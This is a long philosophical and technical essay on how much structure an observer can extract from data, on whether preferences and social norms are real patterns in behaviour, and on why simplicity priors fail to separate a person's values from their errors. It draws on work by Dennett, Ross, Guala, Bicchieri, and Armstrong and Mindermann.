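H_V(Y) is the average number of bits needed to encode Y with the best model in V when the observer doesn't know X, and H_V(Y | X) is the average when the observer knows X. If V contains every possible model, the result is Shannon's measure. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, for example by deciphering the messages.

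Suppose Ana drinks tea when she works at home or relaxes elsewhere, and coffee when she relaxes at home or works elsewhere. All four situations are equally common. An observer who can only add up one score for place and one for activity gets no usable information about her next drink, because she drinks tea half the time in each place and half the time during each activity. But an observer who can consider place and activity together predicts every drink, and so gets one bit of usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the amount of usable information depends on a learner's inductive biases as well as its computing power.

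Finzi and colleagues go further and ask how much structure an observer with limited time would find in the data. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The length of that program, which they call epiplexity, measures structure. The number of additional bits required to encode the data using the program, which they call time-bounded entropy, measures whatever still looks random.

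The difference is extreme for the generators that computers use to produce secure random numbers. Such a generator might stretch a secret 256-bit starting number into a million bits. The output contains only 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure. But if these generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, an observer with realistic computing power who doesn't know the starting number will find nearly a million bits of noise and almost no structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves the general result.

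Observers with less computing power sometimes need to learn more structure than observers with more. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a row of cells that changes according to a simple rule, rule 54, which produces moving objects like the gliders in the Game of Life. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others could work through the steps in between. When computing power was low, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity, the amount of structure learned, rose with computing power, probably because the networks were learning more kinds of moving object and what happens when they collide. Past a certain point, the step-by-step networks predicted better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and no longer needed the objects.

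Finzi and colleagues expect this reversal to be unusual in natural data, where more computing power normally reveals more structure. But the reversal suggests that a predictor able to simulate a whole brain might not need the concept of a preference, even though the pattern would still be in the person's behavior.

The order of the data also matters. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first makes the task harder, because the model has to infer how the game reached it. Given enough computing power, models trained this way learned more structure. They were later better at judging which side was ahead, though not at solving chess puzzles.

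An observer's prior knowledge can have an equally large effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a simulator that generates market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has a lot of structure to learn, but that amount can shrink greatly if the learner is also given the simulator's code.

Usable structure therefore depends on the observer, but once the observer's models and time limit are specified, everyone should get the same answer about what that observer can extract. Xu and colleagues also prove that, if the set of models isn't too complex, a sample of data is enough to estimate the usable information within a known margin of error.

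### McAllister's argument that all patterns are real

McAllister argues against separating real patterns from spurious ones because data can be split into a pattern and a remainder in many ways. Oceanographers, for example, split measurements of sea level in several ways. In one pattern, the sea surface is about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. In another, it is about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of uneven gravity. In a third, it is 0.2 meters higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other because of local causes such as tides and currents.

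Anyone who thinks that only some patterns reflect the world must give a criterion for telling which ones do. McAllister requires that this criterion not assume in advance which structures the world contains, and that it not depend on human choices, such as a rule that noise must stay below 10%. McAllister rejects prediction and short description as criteria and concludes that all patterns are real. The world causes the whole dataset, so on this view any part of it that someone picks out must also have some set of causes in the world.

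The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a sensor reads 7, 7, 7. Someone could split those readings into a rising part, 1, 2, 3, and a falling part, 6, 5, 4, but the rising part is there only because they defined the falling part as whatever was left. The causes of the readings determine the sum, but not how someone divides it. By contrast, if the Earth turned more slowly, the bulge in the ocean would shrink and the effects of uneven gravity would remain. No comparable change would remove the 1, 2, 3 from the sensor's readings and leave the 6, 5, 4.

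As McAllister could point out, people can split the new measurements however they like, too. But an arbitrary pattern would need a new remainder for each new set, whereas the bulge makes all the measurements shorter to describe.

The second condition causes more trouble for Dennett because somebody has to choose the reference language, even though nobody chooses the point at which a description becomes shorter than the bit map. If a pattern passes the test in one reasonable language and fails in another, its status depends on a human choice, which is what McAllister wanted to exclude. The invariance theorem removes this problem for large amounts of data but not for small ones.

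McAllister is also right that one scientist's noise can be another's evidence. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the traces of atmospheric ozone in their measurements. In 2005 R. Elizabeth Griffin used those measurements to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. But Dennett already allowed for several real patterns in the same data. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, McAllister (2011) drew the much stronger conclusion that the world contains all possible structures. If so, calling a learned value a real pattern would be uninformative, since every rival value would be just as real.

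### How much interpretation does a pattern need?

In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse tests whether a pattern is real by asking how short a translation it needs. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the test is a matter of degree, and a pattern that needs a more complex interpretation is likely to be less real.

Millhouse had worked out a similar idea for computers in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*. To say that a physical object runs a program, we need one rule that matches the object's states to the program's states and another that matches the program's inputs to things someone could do to the object. The rules must also correctly predict what would have happened if the input had been different. When several interpretations meet these demands, the best is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

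An observer can interpret a warming rock as playing any game of chess by using a table that pairs each temperature with a move. If there are about 30 legal moves at each turn, each entry takes about 5 bits, so a table for 1,000 moves takes about 5,000 bits, as many as a list of the moves. The moves all come from the table, not the rock, and the table has no entry for move 1,001. Dennett's chess computer in the Game of Life also needs a code for reading its symbols, but that code is fixed and works for every later move.

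Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* quotes passages from the paper, which say that an interpretation tends to be simple when the physical states it groups into one state of the model are similar to each other and different from the rest. The simplicity criterion also gives a reason to reject the account in which Ella mistakes bullets for chocolates, because each new excuse makes the interpretation longer.

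Millhouse's test doesn't settle the original dispute between Brown and Jones, because their accounts may need equally little interpretation. The test also uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure interpretations, so changing the reference language can reverse the ranking of two interpretations of similar length. It works best against interpretations that are far more complicated than their rivals.

### What depends on the observer

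Leaving aside McAllister's view that all patterns are real, the following hold whoever is looking:

- whether a particular description, in a stated language, is shorter than the bit map
- whether a pattern that saves bits on every item is real, once there is enough data to outweigh the difference between languages
- how often an interpretation predicts correctly
- how much structure an observer with stated models and a stated time limit could find

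These can change with the observer:

- which of several real patterns to use, and what to treat as noise
- how serious each wrong prediction is
- whether a faint pattern in a small amount of data counts as real
- which of two accounts is simpler, when they are close in length and make the same predictions

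## Are preferences and norms patterns in behavior, states in the head, or interpretations?

Two learners can predict a person's choices equally well and still assign her different preferences. Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what a preference is. If it is only a pattern in her choices, a learner that captures the whole pattern has captured the preference. If it is a state in her head, a learner could predict every choice and still get the preference wrong. And if it is an interpretation that observers adopt for their own purposes, there may be no fact about what she prefers for either learner to get wrong.

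### Preferences as consistent choices

Revealed preference theory began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe, from economics. He started with choices and imposed one restriction, that a person who picks one bundle of goods over another doesn't also pick the second over the first. Other economists later strengthened the restriction until it matched everything utility theory implied about demand, and worked out how to build a utility function from a finite list of choices.

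Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates the research program from the bolder claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. On that view, "Ana prefers tea to coffee" just means that she would choose tea over coffee in certain circumstances. Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, defends a claim of this kind. It has practical appeal because most of the evidence economists have is about choices, and they would need no further inference to get from those choices to preferences. The same theory could also cover households and firms, whatever goes on inside them.

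The usual objection to treating preferences as patterns in behavior is that choices also depend on beliefs. *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (Guala, 2019) gives an example. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes there because he likes it better. They make the same choice with opposite preferences. A defender of the behavioral view can add what each man would do if he knew that Vesuvio was open, but that brings in beliefs, which economists can infer from behavior only if they already know the preferences.

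Critics also complain that the theory makes explanations empty. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she prefers it" means she chose it because she chose it. A pattern over many meals explains a little more, since it shows that tonight's order wasn't a fluke, but it still doesn't identify a cause.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, also point out that the act of choosing can cause guilt, pride or anxiety, which makes it hard to infer from a choice what is good for the chooser. For example, someone who gives $10 to a collector at the door might have been happier if nobody had knocked.

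### Preferences as judgments

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a person's judgment that one thing is better than another, taking everything into account. This is a form of mentalism, the view that preferences are states of mind. It fits the pizza case, because Tony's judgment and his belief together cause his choice. It also allows for preferences that never lead to a choice, such as a preference for autumn over spring, and it lets researchers use what people say about themselves as evidence.

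But people may not make all the judgments the theory requires. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste and tea on another day to stay calm for an important meeting. To describe her as consistent, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee with no meeting today" and "tea before a meeting". Thoma doubts that the woman forms any attitude that detailed, because on the ordinary day she just wants coffee and doesn't think about meetings.

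Mentalists can drop the requirement of conscious judgment. Functionalists, for instance, count any inner state as a preference if it plays the right role in producing behavior. Beck argues that this keeps the supposed advantages of revealed preference, including that it doesn't depend on the details of psychology. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects Hausman's account on the separate ground that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference.

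### Dispositions with many causes

Guala thinks a preference is a disposition, like the solubility of salt, and that both sides are wrong. A chemist can say that salt dissolves in water without describing what happens to the ions, and an economist can say that Tony avoids pepperoni pizza without knowing why. Tony's preference stays the same even as the mechanism behind it changes. He once got sick after eating the pizza, and the next time someone offers it, his stomach turns. The time after that, he remembers the illness and decides against it, and eventually he refuses out of habit.

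The causes need not be psychological either. Suppose a buyer compares three cars, X, Y and Z, on comfort, speed and price, and always picks the car that wins on two of the three. The rankings are:

- comfort: X, then Y, then Z
- speed: Z, then X, then Y
- price: Y, then Z, then X

A buyer who relies on a mental shortcut may pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, so the preferences go in a circle. A hiring committee of three can produce the same circle by majority vote, even though each member ranks the candidates consistently. The committee's circle comes from its voting rules. Guala points out that changing those rules might remove it, whereas presenting the options differently can't.

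So a machine that learns from choices may learn a preference correctly without learning much about its cause. If it had found only the circle, it would have no basis for recommending one remedy over another.

### Preferences as real patterns in choice

Don Ross, Ladyman's co-author, has argued since the 1990s that Dennett's real patterns explain what economists study. In *The Economic Agent*, Ross (2012) treats a utility function as a description of actual and hypothetical behavior, not of inner feelings. The agent it describes need not be a whole human being. In *Two philosophical blind spots in the pedagogy of undergraduate economics*, Ross (2025) adds that preferences are not representations in the head and that observers attribute them from outside by taking the intentional stance.

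This differs from the claim that preferences are summaries of observed choices. Ross (2020), reviewing a book on decision theory in *Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, The Mind Under the Axioms*, recommends staying close to revealed preference without banning other evidence. A preference can also be real on this view even if some of the person's choices go against it, just as the bar code pattern was real in frames with flipped dots. In practice, somebody then has to decide which choices belong to the pattern and which are noise.

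### The quantitative intentional stance

Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, propose a procedure they call the quantitative intentional stance. An economist first estimates a person's attitude to risk and her beliefs about the odds, using the best available models and evidence. The economist then works out what someone with those preferences and beliefs would do in a new situation. The person's actual choice counts as a gain in her welfare if it matches and a loss if it doesn't. Because real choices are noisy and often inconsistent, Harrison and Ross reject the assumption that every choice expresses a person's aims.

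In an experiment by Harrison and Ng (2016, *Evaluating the expected welfare gain from insurance*), 111 people each made 80 choices between pairs of lotteries and then 24 decisions about whether to buy insurance (data described in Gao, Harrison and Tchernis, 2020, *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*). The economists estimated each person's preferences from the lottery choices and used them to calculate certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the person would find equally good. The welfare effect of buying insurance is the certainty equivalent of being insured minus that of being uninsured.

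The result depends on which model of choice is used. Under expected utility theory, a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Under rank-dependent utility theory, she ranks the outcomes from best to worst and may give bad ones more weight than their probability.

Suppose Ana chooses among lotteries that pay a prize of $X with probability p and otherwise nothing, and she always values them at $p²X, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth $25 to her. Expected utility fits her choices if the utility of x dollars is √x. Rank-dependent utility fits them just as well if each dollar is worth the same to her but she weights a best outcome of probability p by p². No number of lotteries of this form can distinguish the two models.

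Now give Ana $100 and a 10% chance of losing $36, and offer her full insurance for $5. The certainty equivalents of going uninsured are:

expected utility: (0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √64)² = 9.8² = $96.04

rank-dependent utility: 0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × 64 = $93.16

| | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a 50% chance of $100 | $25 | $25 |
| Value of being insured | $95 | $95 |
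| Value of being uninsured | $96.04 | $93.16 |
| Welfare effect of buying | loss of $1.04 | gain of $1.84 |

If Ana buys the insurance, one model implies that she made a mistake and the other that she chose well. An economist could test the models by offering her other lotteries. For example, a 50-50 gamble between $64 and $100 is worth $81 to her under expected utility but $73 under rank-dependent utility. If she could choose between the gamble and a sure $77, the first model predicts that she would take the gamble and the second that she would take the $77.

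Even then, it would be unclear whether the extra weight on bad outcomes is part of what Ana wants. In the rank-dependent model, she treats a 10% chance of loss as if it were 19%. She may be wasting her money if this is because she misjudges the odds, but the policy is good value if it is because she cares especially about the worst case. Ross thinks such caution can be sensible for someone who has little information about the extreme outcomes, which include ruin. Harrison and Ross also let an analyst judge everyone by expected utility if there is an explicit reason to. Whichever standard the analyst uses, it is a normative assumption that doesn't come from Ana's choices.

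The method also needs an assumption about which choices are evidence and which may be errors. If the economist counted Ana's purchase as evidence, it would favor the rank-dependent model and no longer look like a mistake. Harrison and Ng avoided this by estimating preferences from the lottery choices alone, but someone could equally treat the insurance decisions as the evidence and look for mistakes in the lottery choices.

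Harrison and Ross report simulations by Brian Monroe in which the choice of model affected the size of the estimated gains and losses more than their sign. The size can still matter a great deal. *Willingness to Pay for Insurance in Denmark* estimates that Danish households would pay only marginally more than the fair value of their insurance under expected utility, but significantly more under rank-dependent utility.

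Gao and colleagues also needed fewer choices per person because they used the whole group's answers in the estimate for each member. This is a reasonable inductive bias when one person's answers are sparse or erratic. But a person's answers could then have yielded a different estimate if she had taken part with different people.

### Prices built from an arbitrary number

All of this assumes that people have fairly stable preferences before anyone asks about them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this with 55 business students. They showed the students six products with an average retail price of about $70, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two wines and a box of chocolates. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number,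 and then stated the most they would pay. A random procedure turned some answers into real sales, so a careless answer could cost money.

The digits should have made no difference, but students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Across the six products, students in the upper half offered 57% to 107% more than those in the lower half. This effect, called anchoring, suggests that people partly construct a preference when someone asks for it.

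Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. A learner could therefore find a sensible order in the students' answers, even though the dollar amounts were arbitrary. But it would be wrong to treat $56 as what the keyboard was worth to someone regardless of the question. The anchoring may also be weaker than it first appeared. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with common goods and none with lotteries.

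In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel offer a rule for keeping only the dependable part of people's choices. Roughly, x counts as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a student would pay $30 for the keyboard after seeing a high number but not after a low one. The rule then doesn't rank the keyboard against $30, though it can still rank the keyboard above the trackball. A learner that follows this rule may therefore have no advice to give in just the cases where people waver.

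A preference can be constructed without being an artifact of the learner. The students offered those prices, and any observer could have recorded them and found the link to the digits. The risk of an artifact is greater when the learner also writes the questions, because a system that suggests a number before asking for a price may learn its own suggestion.

### Ascribing preferences as a stance

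Stuart Armstrong, who works on aligning AI with human values, argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that an agent's preferences are an interpretation an observer chooses, rather than a fact about the agent. Dennett takes the intentional stance to predict what people will do, whereas Armstrong's stance is meant to work out what people want so that someone can satisfy it. He relies on a mathematical result that the simplest way to predict people need not yield plausible preferences.

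Armstrong argues that preferences feel like facts because evolution gave people similar machinery for empathy. People interpret one another in much the same way, and their goals evolved together with that way of interpreting them. But an explanation that is simple for people may be complicated for other observers. "Thor is angry" once seemed an easy explanation of thunder, though an angry mind is far harder to specify than the laws of electromagnetism. An AI without human empathy could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it would not be wrong.

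In the comments on the essay, a critic compared preferences to temperature, as Davidson had, but allowed for scales that give larger numbers to colder things. The critic argued that having many numerical models of preference doesn't show that preferences are subjective. This is a good reply if the models represent the same preferences on different scales. But a machine that has to act on one of the models still needs to know which way its scale runs, or it might cool what it was supposed to heat.

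The critic also objected that someone who prefers a happy life to one of agony really does like it better, and that an observer who fully understood the mind would presumably know this. Armstrong denied that a generic outsider would find any specific set of preferences, but thought it was enough that people have them in a subjective sense and can define them through empathy and reflection. Engineers would then have to build that human way of interpreting people into an AI. The critic's point is stronger than Armstrong allowed, because inner states are further evidence that could rule out some interpretations. But most machines that learn values have only people's choices and words as evidence.

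*Grokking the Intentional Stance* takes a position closer to Dennett's. It argues that there is an objective fact about how well the stance predicts a given system for a given observer. This doesn't solve Armstrong's problem when two accounts of someone's desires predict their behavior equally well.

### Values as patterns in reward signals

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell accept that values are not objects in the world, but they think people can still be right or wrong about them. They point out that readers can learn about Harry Potter and predict what he will do, although he doesn't exist. They count him as "a thing" to the extent that the books and films can be described more compactly as many depictions of one boy. Similarly, they say a person's values are real to the extent that the reward signals in her brain can be compactly described as coming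 from one consistent valuation. This is Dennett's criterion applied to reward signals instead of choices. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the signals might not compress this way, in which case the skeptics would be right.

The account distinguishes a change in values from a discovery about them. Someone who becomes a parent and starts to find different things rewarding may be best described as having one set of values before and another after. But someone who thought he wanted power may find that he hates stepping on people to get it, and realize that he always would have. His values stayed the same, but his beliefs about them improved. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal, like a television screen going half blue. One commenter objected that some users sincerely value the drug, so calling the rush a fault may reflect how people want to see themselves.

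Another commenter raised the case of rats that dislike very salty food until they are short of salt and then seek it out. Their values might have changed, or they might always have valued a healthy balance in the body. Wentworth and Lorell's test favors the more compact description, so when the two are close in length, the answer can depend on the reference language used to write them. A machine also faces an obstacle that the person doesn't, because she receives the reward signals, while it usually sees only what she does and writes. Her habits or false beliefs may have shaped what it sees.

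### Why norms need more than conduct

A norm poses a different problem because it depends on what people expect of one another. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. A custom doesn't depend on these expectations. People carry umbrellas to stay dry, for example, and would do so even if nobody else did.

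In two villages, everyone takes their shoes off indoors. In one, the streets are muddy and people like clean floors. In the other, people think guests ought to do it. A camera at each front door would record the same behavior, and a learner trained on the recordings could predict both villages perfectly. But if a guest kept her shoes on, the host in the first village might mop the floor, while the neighbors in the second would criticize her. If the council paved the streets, people in the first village might keep their shoes on, but people in the second would probably still take them off.

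The norm is therefore a pattern in a larger body of data that includes complaints, apologies and what people say they expect. It can shorten a description of all this data even when it adds nothing to a description of the conduct alone. Text is useful for finding norms because people write a lot about breaches, while a log of actions may contain hardly any.

People have to infer most norms, as machines do, because they can't look them up. A newcomer to the second village might see twenty guests take their shoes off, all in houses with carpets. The rule could be "no shoes indoors" or "no shoes on carpet". If the villagers all generalize to "no shoes indoors", they will expect one another to take their shoes off even in the first house with a bare floor, and frown at anyone who doesn't. A machine that inferred the carpet rule would then be wrong about the norm, even though its rule fits all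 twenty visits.

Children seem to make such inferences from very little evidence. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt and colleagues let three-year-olds watch an adult do something once, on purpose, without any mention of a rule. When a puppet later did something different, the children often protested as if it had broken a rule.

Shared human inductive biases help sustain a norm, because people who generalized differently from one another would soon stop expecting the same things. To learn the norm, a machine has to predict how people generalize, even if it would generalize differently itself. The norm therefore depends on human minds, but not on who is observing them.

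People's inferences about one another can also sustain a norm even when they are wrong. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students believed other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were themselves. If everyone keeps quiet because of such a belief, the norm survives even though few people privately endorse it. A learner trained on students' private opinions and one trained on what students expect of each other would then give different answers, and each could be accurate about what it measured.

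## Does the simplest explanation of behavior reveal a person's values?

Even a learner that predicts people accurately has to decide which of their actions show what they want and which are mistakes. Suppose Leo never smokes at home and always smokes at parties, and two friends both predict this perfectly but explain it differently. One thinks he wants to quit but gives in when other people light up, and would help him refuse cigarettes at parties. The other thinks he loves smoking and holds back at home out of pointless guilt, and would tell him to smoke there too.

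When several explanations fit the facts equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that the rule can't settle cases like Leo's. They proved part of their argument, but another part depends on a reasonable choice of reference language, and the rest is a conjecture.

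### Splitting behavior into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a learner that already knows a person's whole policy, π, and so has nothing left to observe. Its task is to split the policy into two parts. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, representing what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, biases and slips. The pair is a decomposition of the policy if running the planner on the reward function reproduces it:

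p(R) = π

Leo's policy is to abstain at home and smoke at parties. Suppose that in each place he prefers either smoking or abstaining, and that he either does what he prefers or does the opposite. He could then have any of four sets of preferences, each of which reproduces his behavior when combined with the right errors. A fifth decomposition assigns him no preferences.

| What Leo wants | Where he acts against it | What a helper would do |
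|---|---|---|
| To abstain everywhere | At parties | Help him refuse cigarettes at parties |
| To smoke everywhere | At home | Encourage him to smoke at home |
| To abstain at home and smoke at parties | Nowhere | Support both habits |
| To smoke at home and abstain at parties | Everywhere | Try to reverse both habits |
| Nothing | Nowhere | Nothing, since no outcome is better for him |

Leo could be acting for or against his wants in any situation, so each new situation doubles the number of possible sets of wants. With ten situations, there are 1,024 possible sets.

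### Any reward function fits any policy

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. Leo's behavior is therefore compatible with a reward function under which he cares only about collecting stamps, provided that his planner ignores that function.

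The theorem also shows that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. A learner can therefore always find wants that explain what Leo does, whether it assumes he is fully rational or assumes he always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. The comparison is loose, because whether Leo wants to quit is a question about his psychology, not about what is right. But someone who wants to help him faces a similar gap between what he does and what would be good for him.

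A helper that guesses wrong about what a person values can do much worse than one that guesses right. Regret is the reward a helper loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose Leo's evening is worth 1 if the helper guesses correctly whether he wants a cigarette and −1 if it guesses wrong. A helper that is always wrong loses 2 per evening compared with one that is always right. A helper that alternates between the two guesses loses an average of 1 per evening, whichever Leo wants.

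None of this is very surprising, since the theorem allows any planner, however strange. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer thought this part added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already shown. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was the argument that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

### Three short decompositions that always fit

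A learner could try to exclude strange planners by preferring pairs with short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R), and construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy but explain nothing about it:

- The indifferent planner outputs π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything. Leo does what he does, and nothing matters to him.
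- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate score, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. Leo wants to do exactly what he does.
- The anti-greedy planner picks the lowest score, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. Leo always does what he least wants to do.

These pairs are short because each consists of the policy plus a few instructions. Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. If that instruction takes a bits:

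K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

In the other direction, any program for the policy becomes a program for the indifferent planner with zero reward, which we can write as (p_π, 0), if we add b bits of instructions:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b

Combining the two gives K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program for Leo's full policy takes 50,000 bits, and a and b are 50 bits each. Then every decomposition takes at least 49,950 bits, and the indifferent one takes at most 50,050. The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, with slightly different constants.

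How small these constants are depends on the reference language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if building the degenerate pairs, or reversing the signs of a pair, adds at most c bits. They prove that in any such language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest decomposition. Ordinary programming languages should qualify with a small c, since picking the highest score takes only a short loop. But the invariance theorem doesn't limit how much two languages can differ, so someone could invent one in which the sensible account of Leo is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. Calling such a language unreasonable is a judgment, and there is no generally accepted definition of "unreasonable".

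Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner would ordinarily run the policy once for every available action to find the one that scores 1, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner able to read the reward function's code can recognize this kind of reward and run the policy just once. Limiting only the length of the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the length of the planner still allows the greedy pair. A learner could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally long, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could meet that requirement.

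### The sensible decomposition with its signs reversed

There is another rival to whichever decomposition is correct. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits the policy exactly as well as the original. If the original account is that Leo wants to abstain and acts against that wish at parties, the reversed account is that he wants to smoke and acts against it at home. His two friends disagree in this way, so a reversed account need not sound absurd.

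In a c-reasonable language, the two versions differ in length by at most c bits. A simplicity prior can still strongly favor one of them, because it halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Even 10 extra bits for minus signs would make one version about a thousand times less likely than the other. But which version needs the extra bits can depend on the language. "Score 1 for abstaining" is about as short as "score 1 for smoking", so most of the difference in length comes from the planner. A language with a built-in instruction for finding the highest score makes one version shorter, while a language built for minimizing costs makes the other shorter, regardless of what Leo values.

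### Is the sensible decomposition longer than the degenerate ones?

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length, but they don't show that the sensible pair is longer than them. If the sensible pair were 50 bits shorter than the others, a simplicity prior would favor it over each of them by about a quadrillion to one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and give three arguments.

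Their first argument is that a sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. A full account of the experiment where students' Social Security numbers influenced their offers for various products would have to include how much each offer changed and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such details. But the need for these details shows only that the sensible pair is long. Leo's policy is long too, and a complicated pair might still be the shortest way to generate complicated behavior.

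The relevant quantity is how much more information the sensible pair contains than the policy. Because a pair determines its policy, the following holds approximately:

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π)

The last term is the number of bits that someone who already knows the policy needs to identify the pair. The conjecture is true if this number is large.

The second argument is that people disagree about which actions are mistakes, even when they agree about what someone did. Joan Miller reported in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If reasonable people could disagree about whether each of 200 of Leo's habits was a mistake, and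 each verdict was independent of the others, specifying one set of verdicts would take 200 bits in addition to those needed to describe the policy.

That reasoning assumes that the sensible pair is a judgment people make about Leo. Suppose instead that one system in his brain sets his goals, another pursues them, and together they produce all his habits. The shortest program for his behavior might then work the same way, and people who disagreed about his mistakes would be wrong about how his brain works. A brain probably doesn't divide so neatly, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

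The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer preferences from behavior. This is weak evidence, because nobody has searched all the short programs. One NeurIPS reviewer called an earlier version of the assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. However short the sensible decomposition turns out to be, its reversal is about as short.

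### Which part of Leo's behavior is a real pattern?

Suppose a friend records whether Leo smokes on 1,000 evenings and already knows where he spent each one. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "smokes only at parties" takes 40 bits and Leo breaks it on 20 evenings, listing the exceptions takes about 141 more. The rule is a real pattern by Dennett's test because the total, about 181 bits, is less than 1,000.

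But every decomposition in the table makes the same predictions and leaves the same 20 exceptions, so the saving supports the rule but not any particular split between wants and errors. Suñé and Martínez's stricter test counts against the split, because the bare rule is simpler and carries the same information about these evenings. The split might still be indispensable for other data, such as recordings of Leo's brain.

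Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about machine learning in general: it is good at predicting observable signals but gives less indication of whether it has inferred hidden variables correctly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also uses smoking as an example. A model might accurately predict the behavior of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and still fail to identify what that person values.

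The argument might seem to apply equally to scientific theories, because they also have rivals that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favor either theory, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either one. A helper has to choose between decompositions of Leo's behavior, because ones that make the same predictions recommend opposite ways of helping him.

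A comment on that essay gives a more troubling example. An AI might infer that a coffee drinker would really like to drink less and keeps drinking as much only out of weakness. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people who have never tried heroin really want it and are mistaken to stay away, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

Physicists care about more than prediction, so they separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions to work out what would have happened if things had started differently. They can often test such a claim by rerunning the experiment with a different start. Leo's policy already includes what he would do in every other situation, so testing his behavior further would not settle the disagreement about what he wants.

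### More situations and more people

Watching someone in more situations helps with the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. If she is fully rational, observing her in enough different situations can narrow the possible reward functions to versions that differ only in scale. This may not work for someone who makes mistakes, because she could be making one in any new situation too.

Suppose Leo signs up for a course on quitting smoking. The reversed account can explain this apparent evidence that he wants to quit. On that account, he wants to smoke, and signing up was one more act against his wishes. Asking him doesn't remove the problem, because his answer is also behavior. If he says he wants to quit, then under the reversed planner he is misreporting what he wants. We would normally believe him, probably correctly, but doing so assumes that people usually know what they want and say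 so honestly.

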